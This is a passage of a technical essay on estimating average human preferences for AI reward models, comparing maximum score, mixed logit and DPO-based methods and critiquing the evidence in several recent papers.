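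The majority preference between two responses also doesn't depend on which other responses are in the dataset. In the earlier example with two equal groups, the pooled ranking changed when the third response rose from 2% to 4% of the alternatives. The sign estimator ranks the responses by average utility at both frequencies, because two groups of equal size are always symmetric around their average.

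The method recovers only how responses rank. Doubling the reward doesn't change the sign of any difference between two responses, so the data don't determine the reward's scale. This matters little if utility is a weighted sum of features, because the direction of the weights determines the reward up to scale, and the developer tunes the KL weight anyway. With a more flexible reward model, two reward functions can rank every response identically and still lead to different policies, since the KL-penalised policy depends on the size of the reward differences between responses.

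### Manski's maximum score estimator

Manski (1975) introduced this criterion to econometrics in *Maximum score estimation of the stochastic utility model of choice*. In his model, people choose the first option whenever β·X + u is positive, where X is the difference in features and u is the random part. Maximum score requires only that the median of u is zero for every X, whereas a logit specifies the whole distribution of u. The spread of u can therefore vary with X in any way, as Manski and Thompson (1985) point out in *Operational Characteristics of Maximum Score Estimation*. The 2025 paper on the sign estimator has the same objective but doesn't cite this work.

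Differences in taste fit naturally into Manski's model. If β̄ is the average of people's taste weights, one person's utility difference is

β̄·X + [(β − β̄)·X + noise]

and the bracket plays the part of u. Its spread differs from pair to pair, which maximum score allows, and its median is still zero if tastes are symmetric. The same reasoning covers annotators who share tastes but differ in consistency. Yan and Yoo (2019), in *Semiparametric estimation of the random utility model with rank-ordered choice data*, count this among the method's main attractions, and add that it also works for any mixture of models if it works for each of them.

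The method needs a lot of data. In an interview with Lee (2024), *The ET Interview*, the econometrician Joel Horowitz recounts how Kim and Pollard showed in 1990 that the error shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size. A rough calculation shows why. If the estimated direction is off by a small angle a, the reward misranks a share of pairs proportional to a. These pairs are nearly tied, with majorities that are also proportional to a, so the mistake raises the expected loss by only about a². The sampling noise in the loss comes from the same few pairs and is about √(a/n) for n comparisons. Setting a² equal to √(a/n) gives

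a ≈ n^(−1/3)

Halving the error therefore takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for a logit. The ordinary bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by resampling the data, also fails for this estimator.

Horowitz fixed this by replacing the step in the sign function with a smooth curve that becomes steeper as the sample grows. If the curve stayed fixed, the estimator would converge to the wrong answer. *Two-Stage Maximum Score Estimator* (2020) gives the estimator's convergence rate as n^(−2/5) when the curve is the cumulative normal distribution, so halving the error takes 5.7 times as much data. If the distributions behind the data are smooth enough, the rate can approach the usual n^(−1/2), and the bootstrap works again.

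### From theory to a training loss

Aouad and colleagues prove the cube-root rate for the sign estimator too. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, they bound the angle by (d/n)^(1/3) for d features and n observations. They note that methods that estimate the whole taste distribution without assuming its shape can converge as slowly as n^(−1/d). With ten features, halving the error at that rate would take about a thousand times as much data.

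Finding the exact minimum of 0-1 loss is computationally intractable in general, and gradient descent doesn't work on it because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The researchers therefore replace sign(t) with 2σ(st) − 1 and raise the steepness s from 1 to 15 during training. This resembles Horowitz's smoothing, but his curve gets steeper as the dataset grows, whereas theirs stops at s = 15 regardless of the number of comparisons. Their theorem covers the exact minimum, not this approximation. This may matter little in practice, because scaling up the reward has the same effect as raising s, and training can scale up the reward.

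Using the logistic loss as the smooth substitute would bring back the standard fit, which is sometimes the better choice. *Root-n Asymptotically Normal Maximum Score Estimation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that smooth losses, including the logistic, recover the right direction at the faster n^(−1/2) rate if the features follow a normal or similarly symmetric distribution and the choice probability depends on them only through one weighted sum. In the paper's simulations with two normally distributed features and 1,000 choices, the typical error was about 6 degrees for the logistic loss and 14 degrees for maximum score.

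Differences in taste usually violate the second condition, because the win rate also depends on how much annotators disagree about the features. In the accuracy and warmth example, the pooled fit is off by 13 degrees however much data it uses. So the sign estimator might need roughly a thousand comparisons to do as well as the pooled fit in a problem that small, and many more with thousands of features.

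These rates also assume independent comparisons, but in a preference dataset each annotator judges many prompts and several annotators may judge the same prompt. *Maximum score and non-smooth M-estimators with multiway dependence* (2026) shows that such dependence can change the estimator's limiting distribution. Treating 20,000 labels from 400 people as if they came from 20,000 people could therefore give misleading error bars.

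### Two hundred simulated annotators

To test the sign estimator, Aouad and colleagues needed a population whose average tastes they knew. They took 200 personas from a collection of more than 2,500 "digital twins" that other researchers had built from real people's answers to about 500 survey questions. They chose half by clustering the survey answers and half at random. They gave GPT-4o-mini a summary of each persona's answers and recorded the model's probability of choosing each response in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. For one pair of replies to a user with a mean boss, the probability of choosing the first reply was 0.85 for one persona and 0.5 for another.

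The researchers then fitted taste weights for each persona on 2,880 features from another language model, and treated the average of the 200 sets of weights as the truth. Each training example was a single pick by a randomly drawn persona. With 200,000 comparisons, the sign estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true average weights from 63 to 41 degrees. The share of pairs on which the estimate and the true average disagreed fell from about 12% to 8%. The researchers also repeated the comparison after artificially increasing the variance of tastes.

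| Variance of tastes | Disagreement, pooled logit | Disagreement, sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| 4 times | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| 8 times | 15.4% | 10.0% |
| 12 times | 18.2% | 11.2% |

In the first row the improvement is 29%, though the paper's text reports about 40%. Disagreement is a more useful measure than the angle. If the responses differed equally in every direction, an angle of 63 degrees would mean disagreement on 35% of pairs. The actual figure is a third of that, which means that much of the angular error must be in features that hardly vary across these responses.

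It is less clear how much of the error comes from differences in taste. Multiplying the variance of tastes by 12 raised the pooled model's angle only from 63 to 74 degrees. The researchers didn't report a test in which everyone had the same tastes, and estimating 2,880 weights from single picks would produce a large error even then. The two methods also used different learning rates. The sign estimator clearly did better, but the experiment doesn't show that it did so mainly by removing the bias described in the theory.

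The researchers also tried the EM algorithm from *MaxMin-RLHF* and averaged the classes it found. Two classes did better than the pooled logit, three or five did worse than two, and the sign estimator beat them all without using annotators' identities. The researchers suggest that splitting the sample made the estimates noisier, or that the algorithm stopped at poor solutions. Each simulated annotator had labelled only five pairs, which is very little information for assigning someone to a class, so the result is weak evidence against richer models of taste when each person supplies 50 labels.

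Simulated annotators are useful because the right answer is known, which it never is with real people. The researchers didn't force the personas' tastes to be symmetric, so the estimator can evidently tolerate some asymmetry, but the simulation can't show how asymmetric real tastes are. Language models given part of a person's survey answers predicted the rest with about 88% accuracy, but nobody checked whether the personas choose between chatbot responses as those people would. The personas' strength of preference, which average utility depends on, is even more doubtful. It comes from GPT-4o-mini's confidence in its prediction, which may have little to do with how much the person would care.

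### When tastes are lopsided

On any single pair, the sign estimator ranks first the option that most people prefer. In the earlier example, where 70% of people prefer A by 1 unit and 30% prefer B by 5, it ranks A first, as the pooled model does, although B has the higher average utility. Aouad and colleagues use an example of this kind to show how the standard fit fails, but their own estimator gives the same wrong answer. The preference for A differs from its average by +1.8 for 70% of people and −4.2 for the rest, so the population isn't symmetric.

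Maximum score fails here because it is, as Horowitz describes it, the counterpart of median regression for yes-or-no outcomes. It tracks something close to the median person's preference, which equals the average only when tastes are symmetric. Like the pooled model, it ranks medium summaries first in the summary-length example, and with it the admissions chatbot would still neglect the Pell Grant. Assuming symmetry rules out the case that most worries people about pooling, in which a small group has a lot at stake.

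Some common econometric models aren't symmetric either, such as those that use the skewed lognormal distribution. Anonymous data can partly test the symmetry assumption. Under symmetry, majority preferences follow the order of average utility, so they can't form a cycle. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by more than sampling error can explain, the assumption is false. The 70–30 population would still pass this test, so a developer worried about minorities needs data that link each annotator's choices.

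### Correcting DPO with linked labels

Shirali and colleagues use such links to improve DPO. Ordinary DPO predicts that the first of two responses wins with probability σ(h), where h is the difference in reward implied by the policy, as if everyone had the average utility difference. The researchers add the next term that matters in a Taylor expansion around that average:

P(y₁ over y₂) ≈ σ(h) + ½ σ″(h) · V

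V is the variance of the utility difference across people, and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. When h is positive, σ″ is negative, so disagreement lowers the predicted win rate. The policy must then favour the response more strongly to fit the same data. The correction therefore counteracts shrinkage, most strongly on the pairs people disagree about.

Anonymous picks can't supply V, but two labels from each annotator can, even if they concern different prompts. The method has three steps:

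1. Train a model to predict the probability that one person makes two given choices.
2. Ask it about the same choice twice, and derive Var(p), the variance across people of the probability of making that choice, as one would from repeated questions.
3. Divide by σ′(h)², the squared slope of the logistic function, to convert the variance of probabilities into a variance of utilities.

If the data contain no actual repeats, the model has to extrapolate from pairs of different questions to the same question asked twice.

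The expansion works best when disagreement is mild. Suppose people's preferences for the first response are normally distributed with a mean of 1 unit. If the standard deviation is 1, ordinary DPO learns a difference of 0.83, and the corrected version, given the true variance, learns 1.06. If the standard deviation is 2, as in the earlier example of shrinkage, the correction overshoots, raising the estimate from 0.61 to 1.6. It also doesn't fix the error caused by a strong minority. In the 70–30 example, the solution nearest the ordinary fit moves from 0.06 in favour of A to 0.10, even further from the true average.

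Shirali and colleagues tested the correction only in a small artificial setting, with 40 prompts, 40 possible responses and three equally common types of user. Ordinary DPO favoured responses that suited the middle type, but the policy with the highest average utility favoured responses on either side of these. The correction shifted the policy towards the responses on either side at the strength the theory suggests, and making it stronger helped more. These results are encouraging, but the method remains untested on a language model.

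### Consistency at the price of data

Richer data make it possible to learn the average exactly. Suppose one member of each of m equally common types labels every pair, and the developer keeps only the pairs on which all m agree. If Δ₁ to Δₘ are the types' utility differences, the odds that they all chose the first response rather than all choosing the second are

Π σ(Δᵢ)/σ(−Δᵢ) = exp(Δ₁ + … + Δₘ)

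This is a logit in the sum of the utilities, which is m times the average. DPO on the unanimous pairs, with h multiplied by m, therefore converges to the best policy for average utility. This result does not assume symmetry.

In the 70–30 example, a panel of ten types, seven for A and three for B, would be unanimous only about once in 10,000 attempts, and when it was, the odds would be about 3,000 to 1 that it chose B. The method therefore gives the right answer where the pooled logit and the sign estimator both fail, but it discards nearly all the data.

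Shirali and colleagues prove that a better loss function can't avoid this waste. Their result covers losses that depend on the prompt and responses only through the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give the responses. If there are more than three types, any such loss that reliably finds the best policy must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. A direct method can use those pairs only by giving up this guarantee, as the first-order correction does.

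They tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on HH-RLHF prompts relabelled by three artificial annotator types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Training on unanimous labels raised agreement with the average reward from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. But they redrew the three types' choices on each pair until all three agreed, so every pair yielded a usable label. The test therefore doesn't show how many pairs would go unused with real annotators, who will mostly keep disagreeing about a response if they disagree at first.

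They recommend instead fitting a separate reward model for each type, averaging the rewards, relabelling the comparisons using the average and running ordinary DPO on the new labels. This uses all the data and can still find the best policy, but it requires training and storing several models. It also requires knowing each person's type or estimating it from their choices.

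## Separating consistency from strength of preference

Averaging several reward models, as Shirali and colleagues recommend, makes sense only if a unit of reward means the same thing in each model. Developers usually fit every model with λ at 1, which makes the noise in each group's choices the unit of its reward. Some people choose more noisily than others, so the units differ between models.

An annotator with taste weights of 2 for accuracy and 1 for warmth, and noise of size 1 (measured as 1/λ), has the same choice probabilities as one with weights of 4 and 2 and noise of size 2, because the products of λ and the taste weights are the same. An inconsistent annotator with strong preferences can therefore be indistinguishable from a consistent one with weak preferences.

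This changes what an average of utilities means. Suppose half the annotators prefer A by 1 unit and have a λ of 2, while the other half prefer B by 1.5 units and have a λ of 0.5. Average utility is 0.25 higher for B. But A's supporters pick A 88% of the time, while B's supporters pick B only 68% of the time. Reward models fitted to each group with λ fixed at 1 convert these rates into differences of 2 in favour of A and 0.75 in favour of B, so the average reward is 0.63 higher for A. A mixed logit gives the same answer, however much data is used to fit it. So does training on unanimous panels, because the odds of unanimity depend on the sum of the scaled differences.

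Transport planners can often ignore the problem, because they can forecast bus use and estimate the value of travel time without a separate estimate of λ. It matters when someone adds one person's utility to another's.

A low λ can also reflect factors missing from the model rather than carelessness. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, define differences in scale as differences in how much people respond to factors outside the model, relative to factors inside it. An annotator who judges poems by their rhythm will look erratic under a reward model that doesn't represent rhythm. Repeated questions can distinguish this annotator from one who clicks at random, but they can't distinguish a careless annotator from one with weak preferences, since both contradict themselves.

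### The argument that people differ mainly in scale

Marketing researchers met this problem when they compared datasets. Suppose a developer fits one logit to comparisons by staff and another to comparisons by crowdworkers. The staff's weights on accuracy, warmth and length are 2.0, 1.0 and −0.6, and the crowdworkers' are 1.0, 0.5 and −0.3. From an ordinary test, the developer would conclude that the groups have different tastes, but the crowdworkers' weights are all half the staff's, as they would be if the crowdworkers were noisier. In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed fitting both datasets with a single set of weights and one extra multiplier for the second dataset. If this fits about as well as separate weights do, the analyst can treat the difference as one of scale. The result would be the same, however, if crowdworkers cared half as much about everything.

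Louviere and co-authors later applied the idea to individuals. Well-designed surveys let them fit a separate logit to each respondent, and they argued that respondents' weight vectors were roughly proportional to one another. If so, much of the taste variation in published mixed logits was variation in scale. A model in which only scale varies also needs just one parameter for that variation, the spread of λ, whereas correlated normal weights on ten attributes need 55 variances and covariances.

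Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, a working paper whose journal version came out in 2010, combined the two kinds of variation. In their model, the weights that determine person n's choices are

λₙβ̄ + γηₙ + (1 − γ)λₙηₙ

Here β̄ contains the population's average taste weights, ηₙ is person n's departure from them, and λₙ is person n's scale. The departures follow a normal distribution, and the scales follow a lognormal distribution with a mean of 1. If everyone has the same scale, the model is a mixed logit with normal weights. If everyone has the average taste weights, people differ only in scale.

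The parameter γ lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much a person's departures from the average shrink along with it. Suppose β̄ is (2, 1), ηₙ is (−1, 1) and λₙ is 0.5. With γ at 0, the person's weights are half of (1, 2), or (0.5, 1). With γ at 1, only the average shrinks and the weights are (0, 1.5), so this person gives accuracy no weight. λₙ is therefore a scale in the ordinary sense only when γ is 0.

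Fiebig and colleagues fitted the model to ten surveys about medical tests, mobile phones, pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. The generalised model had the best BIC in seven surveys and the scale-only model in the other three, so the mixed logit with normal weights never came first. Scale differences alone accounted for a larger share of the improvement in fit for medical decisions and phones than for pizza, holidays and cards. The researchers tentatively suggest that scale matters more when the options are complicated. If they are right, scale should matter a good deal when annotators compare two long answers about drug interactions.

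The model needs several choices from each person. With only one, the likelihood is almost flat, so the estimates mean little. With 32 choices from each of 79 simulated people, the model did well. The parameter for the spread of λ had a true value of 0.890 and an average estimate of 0.891. But the simulation drew tastes from a normal distribution and scales from a lognormal one, as the model assumes.

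### Why choices cannot separate scale from taste

Hess and Rose conclude in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that the two cannot be separated. Choices identify only the distribution of the product of the scale λ and the taste weights β, and many combinations of scales and tastes give the same product. For example, if λ and β are both lognormal, their product is lognormal too, so the analyst can assign all the variation to taste, all the shared variation to scale, or anything in between.

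Differences in scale make all the weights large for some people and small for others, so the weights become correlated. Suppose tastes for accuracy and completeness are independent, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the scale λ varies independently with the same mean and standard deviation. The estimated weights will then have a correlation of 0.44. But people who value accuracy may also tend to value completeness, which would produce a correlation without any difference in scale. Hess and Train give an example in which households' responses to rebates and to cheap loans have a correlation of 0.3. Researchers can estimate only this total correlation from the data, which could combine a general liking for incentives, a reluctance to borrow that works in the opposite direction, and differences in scale.

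The generalised model seems to separate the sources because its usual form has only one parameter for correlation, which is labelled scale. A mixed logit with full correlation has one for every pair of attributes. If the usual generalised model fits well, it may be because tastes are correlated, or because the product of a lognormal and a normal has a more suitable shape than a normal alone. Keane and Wasi's larger pizza survey supports the second explanation, since a mixture of normals with no scale parameter fitted it better than the generalised model did. A mixture component with all weights near zero has the same effect as a low λ.

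Hess and Train conclude that a mixed logit with full correlation already allows for differences in scale. This is true if the distribution of weights is flexible enough, but a correlated normal distribution may not be. Fiebig and colleagues point out that changing a person's scale never reverses the sign of a weight, whereas a normal distribution always gives some people the opposite sign. Their evidence against normal weights therefore still holds, even though their interpretation of the scale parameter does not.

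A smaller dispute concerns constants, the bonuses a model adds to particular options regardless of their attributes. Fiebig and colleagues left these unscaled, partly because some respondents always chose the same option, and explaining this through scale produced absurdly large estimates. Hess and Train object that noise affects constants too, so a model that leaves them unscaled doesn't represent scale at all. The nearest equivalent in annotation is a habit of clicking the response on the left. A developer should model that habit separately, because an annotator who always clicks left is perfectly consistent but reveals nothing about the responses.

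Hess and Rose allow two exceptions. An analyst can relate scale to a measured variable, such as a respondent's education or the complexity of the question, although taste differences associated with the same variable can still confound the result. The analyst can also add a second kind of measurement that depends on scale, such as annotators' accuracy on questions with known answers. This second approach still requires assuming that an annotator who is careless about arithmetic is equally careless when judging tone.

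### Looking for a common unit

Economists who want to add up benefits across people usually express them in money. Suppose cₙ is the weight person n puts on a dollar, and mₙ is the vector of amounts this person would pay for one more unit of each other attribute x. Utility, including the scale, is then

λₙcₙ(−price + mₙ·x) + ε

λ appears only in the factor outside the brackets, so it has no effect on willingness to pay. The people with weights of (2, 1) and (4, 2) would get the same ratio, whichever of the two attributes served as the price.

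Estimating the taste weights first and dividing them afterwards can produce a willingness to pay with no finite mean. This happens, for example, if the weight on money is normal with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, because about 2% of people then have a negative weight and others have one very close to zero. Estimating in willingness-to-pay space avoids this by specifying a distribution for mₙ directly and keeping the weight on money positive. People's noise still varies when measured in dollars, and the model represents this through the factor outside the brackets. Hess and Train make this point to correct a common belief that such models are free of scale.

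Reward learning has no agreed counterpart to price, and the choice of unit can determine the result. Suppose one annotator has estimated weights of 4 for accuracy and 2 for warmth, and another has 1 and −1.5. In the usual units, their average taste for warmth is 0.25. If accuracy is the unit, their tastes for warmth become 0.5 and −1.5, which average −0.5, so the average changes from liking warmth to disliking it.

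A good unit would be something that everyone wants more of, or everyone wants less of, and that developers can vary independently of the rest of the response. Length fails the first requirement, since some annotators like long answers. Factual errors meet it, but measuring preferences in errors gives people who care a lot about accuracy less say on other matters. Money would work if annotators could accept a small bonus in exchange for a worse answer, but a dollar usually matters less to a rich person, so adding up dollar values would favour the wishes of the rich.

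Waiting time seems the most practical candidate. Few people enjoy waiting, and a developer can delay a response by ten seconds without changing its text. But annotators would need to be using the answers for their own purposes, because someone paid by the hour might not mind the delay. Another problem, which money shares, is that ten seconds matter more to some people than to others.

Another option is to scale every annotator's utilities to have the same spread over a shared set of responses. This removes λ without requiring a price, and in the two-person example it gives an average taste for warmth of −0.19 if accuracy and warmth vary equally and independently. But it also removes any real difference in how much people care, and whether to compare people's utilities this way is partly an ethical question. A developer can't avoid choosing a unit, since even leaving λ at 1 makes each annotator's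 noise the unit.

### Predicting consistency from annotators' backgrounds

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, use the exception for measured characteristics. All annotators share one reward r, and an annotator with characteristics x picks response 1 over response 2 with probability

σ(λ(x) · (r₁ − r₂)), where λ(x) = ψ₀(x) + g·ψ(x)

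ψ₀ and ψ are known functions of characteristics such as age or education, and g contains the weights to estimate. The researchers fix the coefficient on ψ₀ at 1, since comparisons alone can't determine the size of the reward.

If ψ₀ is a constant, the condition only makes a baseline group the unit. If ψ₀ is a characteristic that only some annotators have, the condition also assumes that this characteristic makes people more consistent. If it actually makes them less consistent, the model can fit the data only by reversing the sign of the reward, so that worse responses score higher. Developers who use the model should therefore choose a constant for ψ₀.

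The loss is convex in the reward weights if g is fixed, and convex in g if the reward weights are fixed, but not in both together. The algorithm therefore alternates:

1. Hold g fixed and move the reward weights one step down the gradient.
2. Hold the reward weights fixed and move g one step down its own gradient.
3. Repeat until the estimates settle.

Liu and colleagues prove that this converges to the right answer, apart from sampling error, if it starts close enough to the truth and the two sets of weights interact only weakly. They also derive confidence intervals for the rewards that include the extra uncertainty from estimating g.

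They applied the method to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM. The estimated λ was 0.28 higher than the baseline group's for annotators aged 55 to 64, 0.20 higher for those somewhat familiar with language models, and only 0.01 higher for fluent English speakers. It was 0.08 lower for annotators who were unsure whether they had ever used a language model directly. The paper describes these as differences in rationality.

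That interpretation depends on the assumption of a shared reward. If people aged 55 to 64 have tastes closer to the average, the shared reward will predict their choices better and they will get a higher λ, even if they are no more careful than anyone else. The model also allows λ to be negative, which the paper associates with non-expert or adversarial annotators, but a person who dislikes the warmth that most others enjoy could also get a negative λ. A fairer test would let some taste weights depend on the same characteristics and check whether the differences in λ remain.

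The intervals around these estimates are also suspiciously narrow, at 0.277 to 0.289 for the 55-to-64 group. The theory assumes the comparisons are independent, but 1,500 people made about 28 each. Age varies only between people, so the number of people limits how precisely anyone can estimate its effect.

The intervals for rewards may err in the other direction, by being too wide. To compare two answers, the researchers add the variances of the two estimated rewards, reasoning that different language models wrote the answers. But both rewards depend on the same estimated weights, so much of the error is shared and should cancel in the difference. In one comparison, the estimated rewards were 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval for the difference ran from −1.14 to 1.18. Over 805 prompts, with unclear cases counted as ties, one chatbot beat another 50.4% of the time, so it had only six more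 wins than losses.

The researchers also used the intervals to select responses. In ordinary best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest estimated reward. A cautious version keeps the one with the highest lower confidence bound, which penalises answers whose rewards are uncertain. The researchers compared the two versions under four selection rules and five values of N, using a separate reward model to score the selected answers. The cautious version scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons. With the plain selection rule, the gain was between 0.7% and 2.2%.

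The confidence bound did not solve the problem of selecting from too many candidates. Under the plain rule, the average score was lower with 128 candidates than with 20, with or without the bound. The experiment used the same fitted reward throughout, so it supports using confidence bounds but doesn't show whether modelling annotators' consistency helped.

### Preference strength within single comparisons

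Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, bring random scale into DPO. Recall that DPO predicts that the annotator's pick wins with probability σ(κh), where h is the difference between the two responses' log probability ratios and κ is the KL weight. MixDPO draws κ from a distribution, either lognormal or gamma, and learns that distribution along with the policy. The loss for each comparison is

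−ln(average over κ of σ(κh))

MixDPO describes this as a mixed logit in which preference strength varies. But it averages within each comparison, as if a different person had made each choice, so it ignores the correlation between one person's choices. The average is then just another increasing function of h, rising from 0 to 1 and equal to one half when h is zero.

If κ is 0.2 or 1.8 with equal probability, for instance, the predicted win rate is 70% when h is 1 and 82% when h is 3, compared with 73% and 95% when κ is fixed at 1. Varying κ flattens the curve at the extremes, but a single policy still has to rank the responses for everyone. Non-Gumbel noise could produce the same curve even if strength did not vary.

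Changing the curve can still affect training, because a flatter curve reduces the loss on surprising labels. With these two values of κ, a label that contradicts the model by 6 units has less than a sixth of the influence on h that it would have with κ fixed at 1. This is useful if the annotator misclicked, but not if they have unusual tastes.

The paper's main result is a gain of 11.2 percentage points on PRISM with Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. GPT-4-Turbo judged each trained model's responses against those of its own starting model, using 425 test prompts from each dataset.

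| Win rate over the starting model | DPO | MixDPO, lognormal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| HH-RLHF, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

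The gamma version produced the largest gain, but on HH-RLHF it did 11 and 17 points worse than DPO. The researchers expected little benefit there because they regard the dataset as more homogeneous, but a model that reduces to DPO when strengths are equal shouldn't do so much worse. The lognormal version is more dependable, with gains of 0.1 to 8.5 points. Some of these gains may be unrelated to differences between people, since learning κ also changes how far the policy moves from its starting point.

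Imai and colleagues also propose the learned variance of κ as a measure of how much preferences vary in a dataset. This variance was generally lowest for HH-RLHF and highest for Community Alignment. But opposed tastes, wrong labels and the wrong noise distribution could all raise it, so it is better to treat it as a measure of how badly a logistic curve fits. The researchers acknowledge that their method models the strength of preferences but not their direction. PRISM and Community Alignment both identify annotators, so an obvious next step is to draw one κ per annotator and multiply together the probabilities of that person's choices before averaging over draws.

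### What ratings add

Ratings provide information about noise that choices do not. If an annotator scores many responses from 0 to 100, the analyst can regress the scores on a reward model's predictions. The slope is the number of points the annotator adds per unit of reward, and the scatter around the line measures the noise in the scores. A logit model fitted to choices identifies only the ratio of slope to noise.

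Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, estimates a slope and an offset for each rater in this way. Most people supply too few scores for reliable separate regressions, so the method moves each estimate towards the population average. The weight on the rater's own estimate is

variance between raters / (variance between raters + sampling variance of this estimate)

If the two variances are equal, the result is halfway between the rater's own estimate and the average. For 1,394 PRISM participants, using a single slope and offset for everyone gave a typical error of 25.5 points in predicting a held-out score. Separate regressions without the adjustment reduced this error by 7.0%, and regressions with it reduced the error by 8.6%, to 23.3 points.

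Most of the gain came from the offsets, which alone reduced the error by 7.5%, while the slopes alone reduced it by 0.7%. An offset is a rater's general severity, which cancels when we compare that rater's scores for two responses. Accuracy at predicting which response a rater prefers was 68.3% before and after the correction. The theory predicts this, because a positive slope and an offset can't change anyone's ranking.

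The method made predictions worse for 28% of raters, and Raj recommends checking its effect on minorities, since it moves the estimates for people with few ratings furthest towards the average. It also leaves the original problem unsolved, because a steep slope may belong to someone who cares a lot or to someone who likes using the ends of the scale. Correcting the slopes before averaging assumes that they differ only because of rating style.

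### Dropping noisy annotators

Many projects deal with noise by removing the annotators who seem least reliable. Some annotators are unreliable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found a PRISM participant who rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, one annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

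Removing unreliable annotators does more than reduce noise if their tastes differ from everyone else's. In PluriHarms, annotators with below-median inconsistency rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the rest, on a 100-point scale. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. According to the paper, removing the more inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

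These numbers show that filtering can change the values in a dataset, but not that the removed annotators were careless. The study measured inconsistency by dividing the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as child harm or privacy, by the variance expected in random sets of that person's ratings, not by repeating questions. By this measure, someone who rates every prompt about child harm at 90 and every prompt about privacy at 50 is perfectly consistent, while someone who gives 10 to the mild requests in each theme and 90 to the dangerous ones is no better than random, even though the second person may be reading more carefully. Their average ratings would be 70 and 50, so the measure could produce a correlation like the one in the study without anyone answering carelessly.

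The figure of 18.6% is also hard to interpret. The appendix describes simulated panels of five annotators, in which using only the more consistent half reversed 17 verdicts and using only the less consistent half reversed 11. It doesn't explain how 18.6% was calculated from these counts. Removing a random half would also reverse some close verdicts, but the paper doesn't report how many. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

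They also found that demographic and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency. Raj found that gender was the only demographic characteristic that clearly affected raters' offsets, and it explained less than 2% of the variance. Neither study measured λ, but both make it doubtful that a developer could identify unreliable annotators from their age or education, though the results of Liu and colleagues might suggest otherwise.

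Agreement with other annotators is an even worse criterion. Suppose 70% of annotators pick the short answer nine times in ten and the other 30% pick the long answer nine times in ten. Everyone is equally consistent, and the short answer wins 66% of the comparisons. If the developer drops the 30% of annotators who agree least with the majority, the short answer's share rises to 90%. The remaining data look much cleaner, but only because a group with different tastes was removed. Agreement with a pooled reward model has the same flaw.

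It is safer to remove annotators only for failing tasks on which tastes can't reasonably differ. PRISM accidentally includes a few of these, such as rating responses that merely repeated the prompt. One annotator gave such a response a 91. Before removing anyone, the developer should compare how the annotators who would be removed and those who would remain answered the same questions. If the two groups lean in different directions, it is better to keep the noisy annotators and collect more labels from them. Giving noisy labels less weight is sensible when estimating something that all annotators share, but when annotators want different things, the weights also determine whose wishes the reward reflects.

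## Choosing from more than two responses

Annotators' choices among three or more responses can reveal disagreement that choices between single pairs do not. But a logit fitted to these choices can give the highest reward to a response that fewer people want than another response, because the logit assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Under IIA, the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on which other options are available.

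### Red buses and paraphrases

Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a blue bus. The bus company then paints some of its buses red, and nobody cares about the colour. Under IIA, the odds between the car and the blue bus must stay even. The red bus is exactly as good as the blue one, so a logit gives each of the three options a third of the commuters. It therefore predicts that a third of the drivers will switch to the bus because some buses were repainted. In reality, half the town would still drive, and a quarter would take each colour of bus.

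The error comes from the random part of utility. The logit draws a separate ε for each option, so the second bus gets another chance of a high draw. But most of what the analyst omits about buses, such as how much someone hates waiting in the rain, applies to both colours.

The red bus/blue bus problem is common in language because almost any response has paraphrases. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a chatbot that guesses a person's favourite pet and can answer "dog", "cat" or "feline". If people divide evenly between dogs and cats, half should choose "dog" whether or not "feline" is on the list. A logit model predicts that adding "feline" will reduce the share choosing "dog" to a third.

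People in these examples want different things, but nobody's preferences change, and IIA fails only when an analyst treats them as one chooser. IIA can also fail because the list of options changes what a single person prefers. Models of taste heterogeneity can handle differences between people, but they can't represent some of the ways a list affects one person.

### How a list can reverse a majority

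Xu and colleagues give the main demonstration in reward learning. In their thought experiment, 60% of people want one kind of response, 40% want another, and people are indifferent between responses of the same kind. Everyone chooses from the same list of two responses of the majority's kind and one of the minority's. The majority splits evenly between its two responses, so the shares are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A logit that matches these shares gives the minority's response a higher reward than each of the others, by ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.29. If people had instead compared one response of each kind, the logit would have correctly given the majority's response the higher reward, by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

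The paper also proves a general version, in which the starting model generates the responses on each list. Under a logit with equal rewards, each kind would win in proportion to its share of the list. A kind that wins less often than that gets the lower reward. Suppose the starting model generates the majority's kind 80% of the time and each list has four responses. Among lists that contain both kinds, the majority's kind makes up 66% of the responses on average, so it needs the support of more than 66% of people to get the higher reward. A 60% majority is not enough. The problem is worse when the starting model already generates what most people want. With pairs, the threshold is 50%, because a list that contains both kinds always has one of each.

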